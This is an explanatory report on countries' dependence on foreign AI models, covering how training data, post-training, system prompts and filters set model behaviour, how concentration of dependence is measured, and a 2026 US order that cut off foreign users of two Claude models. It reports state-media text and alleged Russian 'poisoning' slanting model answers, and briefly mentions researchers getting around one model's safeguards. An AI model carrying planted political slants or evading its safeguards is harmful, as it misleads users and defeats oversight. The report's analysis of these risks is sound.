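# National dependence on foreign AI models whose values are set abroad

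## Who decides how an AI model behaves

Most countries use AI models built by a few companies in the United States and China. These are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, and ministries, firms and individuals now use them to answer questions, draft letters and carry out tasks. A supplier state is the state whose law binds a model's maker, and a dependent country is one that relies on models made under another state's law. Many dependent countries now see this reliance as a weakness. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) lists among their motives for wanting their own AI the fear of foreign influence operations, the wish to see their culture and language represented, and the danger of relying on outside suppliers in a conflict or trade war.

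Ukraine is one country that depends on a foreign AI model. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025) that Diia.AI, the assistant on the state's public services portal, runs on Google's Gemini model. The assistant's first task was to issue income certificates, but a citizen might instead ask it which country Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014, belongs to.

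The answer may depend on the language of the question. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to rate twenty statements about the war, ten with a Russian slant and ten with a Ukrainian one, in 112 languages. The score is the average agreement with the Russian-leaning statements minus the average agreement with the Ukrainian-leaning ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. Pooled over the three models, the score was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but less firmly in Russian, which many Ukrainians speak, than in Ukrainian. The size of this gap may not carry over to conversations with Diia.AI, which uses an older version of Gemini, but no Ukrainian official chose the gap, and quite possibly nobody at Google did either.

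### From training text to the user's screen

A company first trains a model on a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. It chooses the text, but only from what other people publish and leave open to collection. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open collection of training text, for state media, which they define as outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. These outlets supply only about 0.2% of the English pages, but 7.8% of the Belarusian and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. Among the English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump in that share happened mostly because independent publishers had begun to block the programs that collect web text.

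Even modest amounts of government-scripted text can change a model's answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 2, an older model from Meta, and trained it further on Chinese newspaper articles that the government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it called China a democratic country. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese beforehand, which probably made it easy to influence. Undoing this influence in a finished model is hard, and a fresh training run takes months and a great deal of money. Users would not notice the influence because they have no other version of the answer to compare.

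The documents an assistant looks up before it replies can also affect its answers. Li and colleagues tested four models from 2024 with questions on 251 disputed territories. When the models looked up a country's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were the English ones that states write for foreign readers. Whoever runs the search index controls which documents the assistant can find, and can change them without changing the model.

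In post-training, which follows the main training run, the company shows the model examples of good answers and rewards it for producing more like them. The model learns much of what it refuses at this stage. The supplier can redo post-training in days or weeks and release the result under the same product name, so a user would have to save old answers and ask the same questions again to notice the change. Post-training can probably override what the model learned from the training text, at least on subjects that someone thought to check. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on ten prompts about Taiwan's status, in Chinese and in English. Fifteen took inconsistent stances in the two languages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini got full marks in both. Waight and colleagues doubt that such consistency proves much, because a company could train away the difference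 between languages without removing the underlying slant.

Developers use post-training to fit a model to a behaviour policy, the set of written or trained-in rules that determine what the model says, refuses and does. Some companies publish their policy, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, while others leave it implicit in their training examples. In China, the state dictates part of the policy through content rules. A company can edit a written policy quickly, but the model's behaviour does not change until someone trains or instructs it accordingly. If the policy is public, outsiders can compare the old and new wording, though the model may not follow either.

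The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, can change the model's behavior much faster. The operator of the service (for Diia.AI, the ministry) can rewrite it between one question and the next. The model's supplier may add its own instructions. The user normally sees none of this text.

Changes near this level can be abrupt, as an American case with no foreign supplier shows. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot at America.gov. When users asked about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, it replied that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections," as The Straits Times reported in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The chatbot still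 contradicted President Trump on inflation. A change this narrow would fit an edited instruction or a new filter, but the White House did not explain it, and nobody outside could tell which it was or whether anyone had ordered it. The change was easy to spot only because Democratic politicians had already circulated the earlier answers.

Filters are separate programs that screen questions before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. According to the OECD, Diia.AI runs every query through a filter that blocks "potentially harmful or suspicious content". Operators and suppliers can both run filters and add a topic to them within minutes. The user cannot tell a filter's refusal from one that the model learned in training.

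Finally, the supplier's terms of service, its list of permitted countries, and its home country's export controls determine who may use the model at all. These rules can change overnight, and users who lose access notice at once because the service stops. This happened in June 2026, when a US order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's model Claude.

### Hosted models and open weights

The form in which a dependent country gets a model determines how many of these settings it can change. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its supplier or a cloud company, and people use it over a network. The supplier can change or withdraw it remotely. The supplier of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with enough computing power can run and alter a copy.

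Ukraine uses a model that Google hosts and is also building its own from a Google model with open weights. Diia.AI depends on the hosted model, Gemini, although part of the system runs on the state's own machines, and data from state registries stays there. *Siaivo*, a page of the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, announced the name that Ukrainians chose for their own model, which is based on Gemma 3. The ministry and its partner, the phone company Kyivstar, picked Gemma for its command of Ukrainian and how well they could control it in training, according to *A Ukrainian LLM will be trained using Google’s Gemma model* in the Odessa Journal. They continue its main training on Ukrainian text and then adjust its answers. Starting from existing weights saves a lot of money. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua put Kyivstar's initial investment at $1.5 million to $2 million, compared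 with the $100 million it says Bulgaria spent on its national model.

| Where behaviour is set | Hosted model | Open weights run at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The supplier chooses it | The supplier chose it; the holder can add text but not remove what is there |
| Post-training | The supplier does it, and may let customers make limited adjustments | The holder can redo it |
| Behaviour policy | The supplier writes it | The holder can write its own, and must then train or instruct the model to follow it |
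| System prompt | The customer writes one, and the supplier may add another | The holder writes it |
| Filters | The supplier and the customer can each run them | The holder runs them |
| Access | The supplier or its state can end it | Nobody can recall the copy, but new versions and chips still come from abroad |

The holder can use the freedoms in the right-hand column only if it has the engineers and computers to do so. A ministry that downloads a model and runs it unaltered inherits every choice its maker made. Chatham House, the British policy institute, considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but says that relying on them may still be a form of dependence.

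### Access risk and behaviour risk

A dependent country faces two risks. Access risk is the chance that a foreign government or company withdraws or restricts a model. Behaviour risk is the chance that a model in use serves foreign political aims, or changes its behaviour because of foreign politics. Supplier concentration, which economists can measure, bears most directly on access risk. It is a weaker guide to behaviour risk, because a country with ten suppliers may find the same slant in all of their models.

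Securing access to a foreign AI model can leave its behaviour unchanged, because access depends on who controls the machines and the permissions, while behaviour depends largely on training. Cloud companies now sell a good deal of protection against losing access. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes clouds operated by a local firm, and "air-gapped" clouds that have no connection to the supplier's global network and should keep running if the supplier cuts that network off. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. None of this lets a customer open up a proprietary model and change its answers. Many of these products chiefly offer to keep data inside the country, which protects privacy but does not correct a model that gives slanted answers about, for example, a disputed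 border.

Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI adapts its models to partner countries' languages and needs, which could in principle include changing an answer that a government objects to. The country still needs permission from OpenAI and the US government to keep using the adapted model. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that partner countries could become strategically bound to American interests because they need access.

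Downloading a model's open weights removes most of the access risk for that version. It also removes part of the behaviour risk, because a copy on a ministry's own machines does not change when politics change in Washington or Beijing. However, any slant from training stays in the copy until somebody finds it and trains it out.

### Three sources of foreign influence

The most obvious source of control over a model's behavior is a law or order from the supplier's home government. The Chinese government can require Chinese companies to train their models to give certain answers, and the US government can tell American companies whom to serve. Companies must comply even if they dislike the rule.

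Companies also make political choices that no government asked for. Waight and colleagues mention two American examples. Elon Musk's xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. Users in other countries got both the original behaviour and the correction without having a say in either.

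The unplanned effect of training data is harder to measure. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) had already used questions on 251 disputed territories to show that a model may assign the same land to different countries in different languages. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tried to separate bias that comes from a model's training from bias that depends on the language of the question. It tested five models on four East Asian disputes in four languages, with four wordings of each question. A Korean model mostly took Korea's side in Korea's disputes, whatever the language. Qwen1.5, a Chinese model, was inconsistent about the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, which both Japan and China claim. In Korean it sided with China in three of the four wordings, while in English it sided with Japan in two and gave no clear answer in the other two.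 Because the questions were few and the models were small and are now old, these results show that both effects exist but give little indication of their size.

Waight and colleagues present two pieces of evidence that state control of the media contributes to such differences, beyond any more favourable view of China that people writing in Chinese may hold. In their experiment with Llama 2, scripted articles shifted the model's answers further than unscripted articles from the state-controlled press on the same topics and dates, so the scripting itself had an effect. They also compared 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English, which ordinary patriotism would not obviously explain. They concede that each result has other possible explanations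 and base their case on their six studies together. Chupilkin's scores also correlate with countries' votes on Ukraine at the United Nations, though only loosely (0.38), and Chupilkin did not trace the scores to particular training texts.

If this account is right, a model's answers can reflect the views of a state other than the supplier state. Chinese state articles influence American models, and a Ukrainian who uses Gemini, an American model, may be exposed to Russian text. Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has been unintentional so far, but they expect governments to see the opportunity. Some Ukrainians think Russia already has. Danylo Tsvok, an expert interviewed by RBC-Ukraine for *AI with Ukrainian DNA*, said that Russia has its own ways of "poisoning" the models on the market and that a Ukrainian model should leave no doubt about Crimea.

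A model's answer can look the same to users whether it results from a government order, a company's decision or an accident in the training data, but the source determines who can correct it. A government can repeal its order and a company can reverse its decision. Nobody chose the accidents in the training data, so someone has to discover them before anyone can correct them.

Dependent countries have three main responses. A country can build a national model, which the state funds or directs to control how it is made and how it behaves. It can download open weights and run them domestically, with or without changes. Or it can keep using a foreign supplier and obtain a behaviour guarantee, which is a promise in a contract or published policy about how the model will behave.

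## Measuring a country's dependence on foreign models

A government choosing among these responses needs to know how much it depends on foreign models and who supplies them. Economists have long asked the same about other imports. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, studied how Germany had used trade to gain power over its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. Bulgaria did a large part of its trade with Germany but accounted for only a small part of Germany's, so a break in trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more. Hirschman called the power to threaten such a break the influence effect. The supply effect is the strength a country draws from the imported goods themselves, for instance by stockpiling them or buying from partners it trusts. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian writing on interest.co.nz,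 sees the supply effect in today's stockpiles of rare earths and in attempts to make more semiconductors at home.

Most dependent countries need their AI suppliers much more than the suppliers need them, roughly as Bulgaria did with Germany. A small country's ministries may rely on one American model for much of their daily work, while their fees make up a very small share of the company's revenue.

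### Concentration, importance and substitutes

Hirschman's book also contained an early version of what is now the standard measure of concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 10,000 with a single supplier and 1,000 with ten equal suppliers. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same value, which is often easier to picture. For comparison, the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

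A concentrated supply of something trivial, or of something that buyers could easily replace, is no great danger. The European Commission's *Strategic dependencies and capacities* (2021) therefore used three indicators when it searched more than 5,000 traded products for weak points after the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Vicard and Wibaux (2023), in *EU Strategic Dependencies*, set out the thresholds:

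- Concentration: the index for the EU's imports from outside, counted by country of origin, must exceed 4,000 (0.4 on the Commission's scale of 0 to 1).
- Importance: imports from outside must make up more than half of all that member states import, including from one another.
- Substitutability: imports from outside must exceed everything that member states export, a sign that Europe makes too little of the product to replace them.

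In the most sensitive industries, 137 products met all three conditions, and China supplied about half of their import value. The Commission considered 34 of them more vulnerable than the rest because buyers had few alternatives.

Vicard and Wibaux found two weaknesses when they applied the method to trade from 1996 to 2019. First, the importance test adds nothing, because every product that passes the substitutability test also passes it. Member states' exports to one another are also their imports from one another, so outside imports that exceed all exports must exceed half of all imports. Second, the list is unstable. About one in five products on it in 2018 had dropped off a year later, and close to half of those on it in 2014 were gone by 2019. Solar panels left the list while the EU had a tariff on Chinese ones and returned after it lifted the tariff. A government that bans a foreign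 chatbot from its offices could improve its figures in the same way, even if it had no replacement.

Measures of dependence usually give too little weight to how easily buyers can switch. *Quantifying strategic dependance* (2026) simulated a 10% rise in the price of all imports from outside the EU and ranked products by the resulting loss of welfare. Basic metals ranked as highly strategic, although their supply is only moderately concentrated. Many textiles and foods have concentrated suppliers but caused smaller losses because buyers can switch. AI models probably vary in the same way. An office that uses a chatbot to polish letters can change supplier in an afternoon, whereas a hospital that has built a model into its records system may need months of testing.

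The Commission's calculation uses data on trade in physical goods, which excludes subscriptions to hosted models. The Commission assessed cloud computing separately, as a technology in which Europe lags. Calculating the three indicators for AI models requires starting from data on use and deciding whether to add up the shares by company or by country.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

Whether to measure dependence by company or by country depends on who can interrupt supply. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange payments abroad, began in the 1970s as one project among several. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Banks built it for efficiency,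 but governments could also use it for coercion.

A state with power over a hub can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. The
second name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. To do either, a state needs legal or physical control over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that let it act. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, yet the EU could rarely use it in either way, because the EU's powers over finance were scattered and its members had to agree. The United States had the Treasury's sanctions office and could pressure foreign banks. Farrell and Newman found that on the internet, the United States could exploit only the panopticon effect, because it could compel technology companies to hand over foreigners'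 data but had no institution for making them cut other countries off.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) narrow that gap in *Sovereign by necessity?*, which applies the theory to AI models and describes the June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Claude as a chokepoint closing. They point out that the hub here is a handful of products and the clouds that serve them, whereas Farrell and Newman had studied networks. This difference slightly favours the customer, because a ministry can change models on its own, while a bank cannot leave SWIFT unless other banks leave too. The number of suppliers stays small mainly because training a leading model is expensive.

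Hosted models also create a panopticon effect, since a ministry that uses one to draft letters sends them to the supplier's machines. Running open-weight models inside the country removes both this exposure and the chokepoint. The theory does not cover behaviour risk, which arises because a model writes the text itself, whereas SWIFT carries payment instructions written by banks. Whoever trains the model can therefore affect what a ministry writes without blocking or reading anything.

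### A worked example

Take an invented country in which three American companies supply 45%, 25% and 15% of all use of AI models. A hosted Chinese service has 10% and a domestic model 5%. By company, the index is

45² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 3,000,

equivalent to a little over three equal suppliers. If the US government can bind all three American companies with one order, however, they count as one supplier with 85%:

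85² + 10² + 5² = 7,350.

This is equivalent to fewer than one and a half equal suppliers. Whenever two suppliers with shares *a* and *b* come under one control, the index rises by 2*ab*, so grouping matters most where the largest suppliers share a government. The Commission's threshold of 4,000 falls between the two results. (The Commission also leaves domestic supply out, which would raise them to about 3,300 and 8,100.)

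The figure by company is still useful for describing exposure to events that affect one supplier at a time, such as an outage, a price rise or a new content policy. Woodward and Rogoyski add bankruptcy, since the leading AI companies have borrowed far ahead of their earnings, though they expect a buyer would take over a failing company.

Now suppose that the customers of the second American company, with 25%, switch to a Chinese model with open weights and run it on machines at home. The American share falls to 60% and the Chinese share rises to 35%:

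60² + 35² + 5² = 4,850.

The share of use that a foreign company or government could revoke remotely falls from 95% to 70%. The share that relies on models with values set abroad stays at 95%, because a copied model keeps its training until the holder changes it. Within that 95%, some of the influence moves from American to Chinese developers. The index by company does not reflect the improvement in access, since it stays at 3,000 if the weights come from a second Chinese company and rises to 3,500 if they come from the Chinese company that already had 10%.

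Suppose the country also keeps spare computers ready to run the same Chinese open model as a fallback, and that they can take over half of the work done on American models. A US order would still interrupt 60% of use, but half of that could resume.

| | At first | After the switch to open weights | With a tested fallback as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index by supplier state | 7,350 | 4,850 | 4,850 |
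| Share revocable from abroad | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Share that a US order would leave without a model | 85% | 60% | 30% |
| Share with values set abroad | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The fallback does not change the index, although it may do more for the country's security than the switch did. It also increases behaviour risk. After a US order, 70% of the usual work would continue, but Chinese models would handle nearly all of it (65% of the usual work). Using a second American company's model as the fallback would avoid this, but it would fail if one order bound both companies.

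These figures assume that the fallback works, which only a test can establish. Staff would have to move real tasks to the spare machines for a day or more and count how many they could finish. The software around a model often needs adjusting too, and the replacement may be weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The gap is probably smaller for a task like translating a form, but a country that wants AI for cyber defence should count such a fallback as only a partial replacement.

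In real countries, the line between domestic and foreign models is less clear than in the invented one. If the invented country's domestic model runs on an American cloud, a US order could stop 90% of use at first instead of 85%. If developers built it from an American model, as Ukraine is doing with Gemma, some of its values also come from abroad. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) therefore advise governments to map their dependence layer by layer, from minerals, energy and chips up to models and applications. They think almost no country can be self-sufficient in every layer, and they recommend spreading the risk among partners. Brookings and CEPS, the two think tanks behind the report, disclose that their donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in that conclusion, but the concentration of chipmaking alone makes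 it hard to dispute.

### What the usage data cover

Public estimates of chatbots' market shares disagree widely. Statcounter (2026) counts how often people click through from a chatbot to another website. Similarweb estimates traffic to the chatbots' own sites, with results given in The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*. The American Bazaar reported shares from Sensor Tower that match the firm's estimates of monthly users. Squaring and adding the shares from each source gives very different indices for what is supposedly one world market.

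| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | Index by company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks to other websites, March 2026 | 78.2% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 0.02% | about 6,250 |
| Web traffic, February 2026 | 61.7% | 24.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% | about 4,400 |
| Monthly users, end of May 2026 | 46% | 27.7% | 10.3% | under 5% | about 3,000 |

The different months explain little of this. ChatGPT's share of clicks fell from 84.21% in April 2025 to 76.85% in April 2026, according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026), which is far too slow to explain a gap of 32 points between March and May. The different methods explain more of it. A person who tries three assistants in a month counts three times among monthly users, and a chatbot that seldom links to other sites adds few clicks to Statcounter's count. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has a share 160 times as large in the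 traffic figures as in the click figures.

The three measures agree much more closely when suppliers are grouped by country. American companies have a share of at least 84% on each measure, so the index exceeds 7,000 on all three. However, world totals are a poor guide to any single country's dependence, and they include the United States itself.

The newest national figures come from *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a compilation by the marketing agency Momentic that compares visits to seven large chatbots. In September 2026 ChatGPT led in 16 of the 18 countries listed besides the United States. In Italy, Gemini was narrowly ahead of ChatGPT, with 44.8% against 43.5%. Both are American, so a US order could affect at least 88% of Italian visits to the seven chatbots. DeepSeek led in China with 73.2% of visits to the seven, but this figure is a poor guide to the Chinese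 market because many people there use domestic services that are little known abroad. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption 2025* also found DeepSeek strong in Russia, Iran and Cuba, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. Dependence on Chinese models may therefore be highest in countries that the American companies have left or never entered.

Small countries are the hardest to measure. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* omits eleven countries, including Estonia, Iceland, Senegal and Serbia, from its averages by age for lack of data. Its usage rates count only visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they cannot show a move to a Chinese or domestic service. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* ranks 144 countries by messages per person in the second quarter of 2026. The ranking shows where people use ChatGPT heavily, but calculating ChatGPT's share of a country's chatbot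 use would also require data on messages sent to its competitors.

All of these sources measure people who open a chatbot. A Ukrainian who asks Diia.AI for an income certificate is using Gemini, but through a government portal, so they would not be counted as a visitor to Gemini's site. The sources also miss people who use models inside office software, hospital systems and customer service lines, where a sudden cut-off would probably do the most damage. A ministry could learn more about its own dependence from its invoices and software contracts than from any published market share.

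Use of open weights leaves even fewer traces. Hugging Face, a website where many developers publish models, shows how often each one has been downloaded, but downloads are a poor measure of use. One download can serve an entire civil service for years, while an automated test may fetch the same files every night. The public count also isn't broken down by country, and people can share copies without returning to the site. In the invented country, the 25% of use that moved to machines inside the country would disappear from web traffic data and might appear as a single download. An analyst who relied on traffic would see only the other 75%, put the American share at 80% (60 of 75) instead of 60%, and miss the Chinese open model.

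Woodward and Rogoyski say two countries control about 90% of the computing power that companies use to develop and run the most advanced AI systems. They appear to have taken the figure from an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Without the split between the two countries, the concentration index could be anywhere from about 4,000, if they held equal shares, to about 8,000, if one held nearly everything. Control also differs from location. An American company's data centre in Norway is subject to Norwegian law, but its owner also answers to the US government. A country that plans to run open weights in an emergency needs to know how many suitable machines it could control, and whether they would keep working without foreign software or permission.

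### Oil, minerals and satellite navigation

Politicians often compare AI with oil. The comparison is useful where it draws attention to stocks, alternative suppliers and the time needed to replace a lost source. But dependence on oil carries less risk from the chokepoint effect. Farrell and Newman observe that the oil market has so many sellers and so much trade that it has no single point of control. A refinery that loses one supplier can usually buy from another at a higher price. In this respect, AI models are more like certain minerals whose supply is dominated by one country.

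Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, look instead at oil contracts. In the twentieth century, American and British companies obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East, which gave them enough control to challenge the host governments' own. Yew and colleagues see a similar danger when companies sell "sovereign" AI to states. They acknowledge that the likeness is limited, because oil companies came for a resource that the host country already had, whereas AI companies present AI as a resource that they bring with them and that any country can grow. If relations broke down, a government that seized a data centre might therefore be left with machines and no model that it could open or update, while states that nationalised their oil fields kept the oil.

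Models also differ from oil in how they are stored. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks worth at least 90 days of net imports, which run down when used in a crisis. Model weights fit on ordinary disks, are not depleted by use, and can be run on any number of machines from one copy. Export controls do little to restrict something so easy to copy. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000 because the knowledge and software had spread anyway.

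But stored model weights become outdated much faster than stored oil deteriorates. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated cyber attack as the best one from eighteen months earlier. A country that had stored the older model could still use it to summarise documents, but would face attackers with far better tools. Countries therefore need to replace their stored weights regularly, which depends on foreign developers continuing to publish new ones.

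Unlike minerals and oil, AI models can also give answers that conflict with a country's positions. Cobalt makes the same battery whether it comes from a hostile country or a friendly one. Yew and colleagues give the example of Dokdo, islands that South Korea holds and Japan claims. OpenAI's GPT-4 described their ownership as disputed, contrary to Seoul's position, and this spurred Korean efforts to build domestic models even though the supply of foreign ones was never in question.

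Satellite navigation offers the closest precedent for that kind of reaction among allies. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that an ally's assurances of access are never fully credible, and that assurances about AI are weaker still because private companies owe duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

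Galileo shows that allies will pay for a duplicate of GPS, but it gives less reason to expect that a duplicate would work well for AI. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, and its first services began in December 2016. GPS changed slowly enough in those years for a latecomer to catch up. A national AI model that took even three years to build would enter a different market from the one its planners had studied, and its builders would have to keep renewing it. A small country that joined a regional AI model would still need to ask who could exclude it, since Britain helped pay for Galileo and then lost access to its encrypted government signal when it left the EU.

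The degraded GPS signal was a kind of behaviour risk, since the service continued while the United States set its quality to suit American policy. Users could at least measure the error. A surveyor with a receiver at a known position could calculate it and broadcast a correction to others nearby. Correcting a model's answers about a border or a war is harder, because a ministry must first decide what the right answer is, and people in the supplier state may not accept it.

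## The June 2026 US order that cut off foreign users of Claude

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to stop providing its two newest models to foreigners. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The one that had been publicly available came back 19 days later with stricter filters. The United States had restricted exports of AI chips for years, but it had never used export controls against a model that people were already using.

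### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, compared with 45.7% for the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

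The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic disabled both models that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said its other models would keep working.

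Woodward and Rogoyski recount that businesses that had built the two models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no claim under their contracts. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had lost Fable 5. The model was three days old, so few of them can have depended on it heavily, and most could go back to Opus 4.8. Security teams that used Mythos 5 had a harder time because no public model matched it at finding software weaknesses.

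On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), while allied governments still did not know when they would get either model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

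The department dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Although Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when its other security partners, American and foreign, could use it.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a small group of vetted organisations |
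| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Open to approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Open to the public, with a new filter | Open to approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies at once, and the department does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

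Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for a ban that applied equally to Finnish hospitals and Russian spy agencies. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these provisions against all foreigners.

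It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export, because the user receives only text, never the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have had little purpose if the department already had that power.

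The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether responding to a user releases the technology behind the model. The department could reply that access lets a rival copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct much of the source code from it, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to count as a release before.

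Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the department and found its legal theory plausible on its face. The regulations define technology broadly enough that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyber attack, might be controlled. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

No court has decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The department could therefore send another such letter based on the same contested reading of the law. A company facing criminal penalties will probably comply first and argue afterwards, as Anthropic did.

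The order's wording made a worldwide shutdown hard to avoid. The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. To block only the users the order covered, Anthropic would have had to check their location and their citizenship or residence status. A network address gives only a rough location, and an ordinary subscription does not require proof of citizenship or residence status. Anthropic might have built such checks in a few months, but the order took effect immediately.

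### Disputed reasons

Officials and Anthropic agree that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, said the method made the model usable as a cyber weapon. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused.

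Anthropic called the finding narrow. It said the government had at first provided only verbal evidence, and that the weaknesses the model had found were minor and already known. The company reported that in later tests several less capable models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government did not publish any tests of its own.

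Two other explanations circulated. Semafor reported that US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. A China-linked group was also reported to have gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this report rested on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. Others saw the order as an escalation of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists all three explanations and thinks the public may never learn which was decisive.

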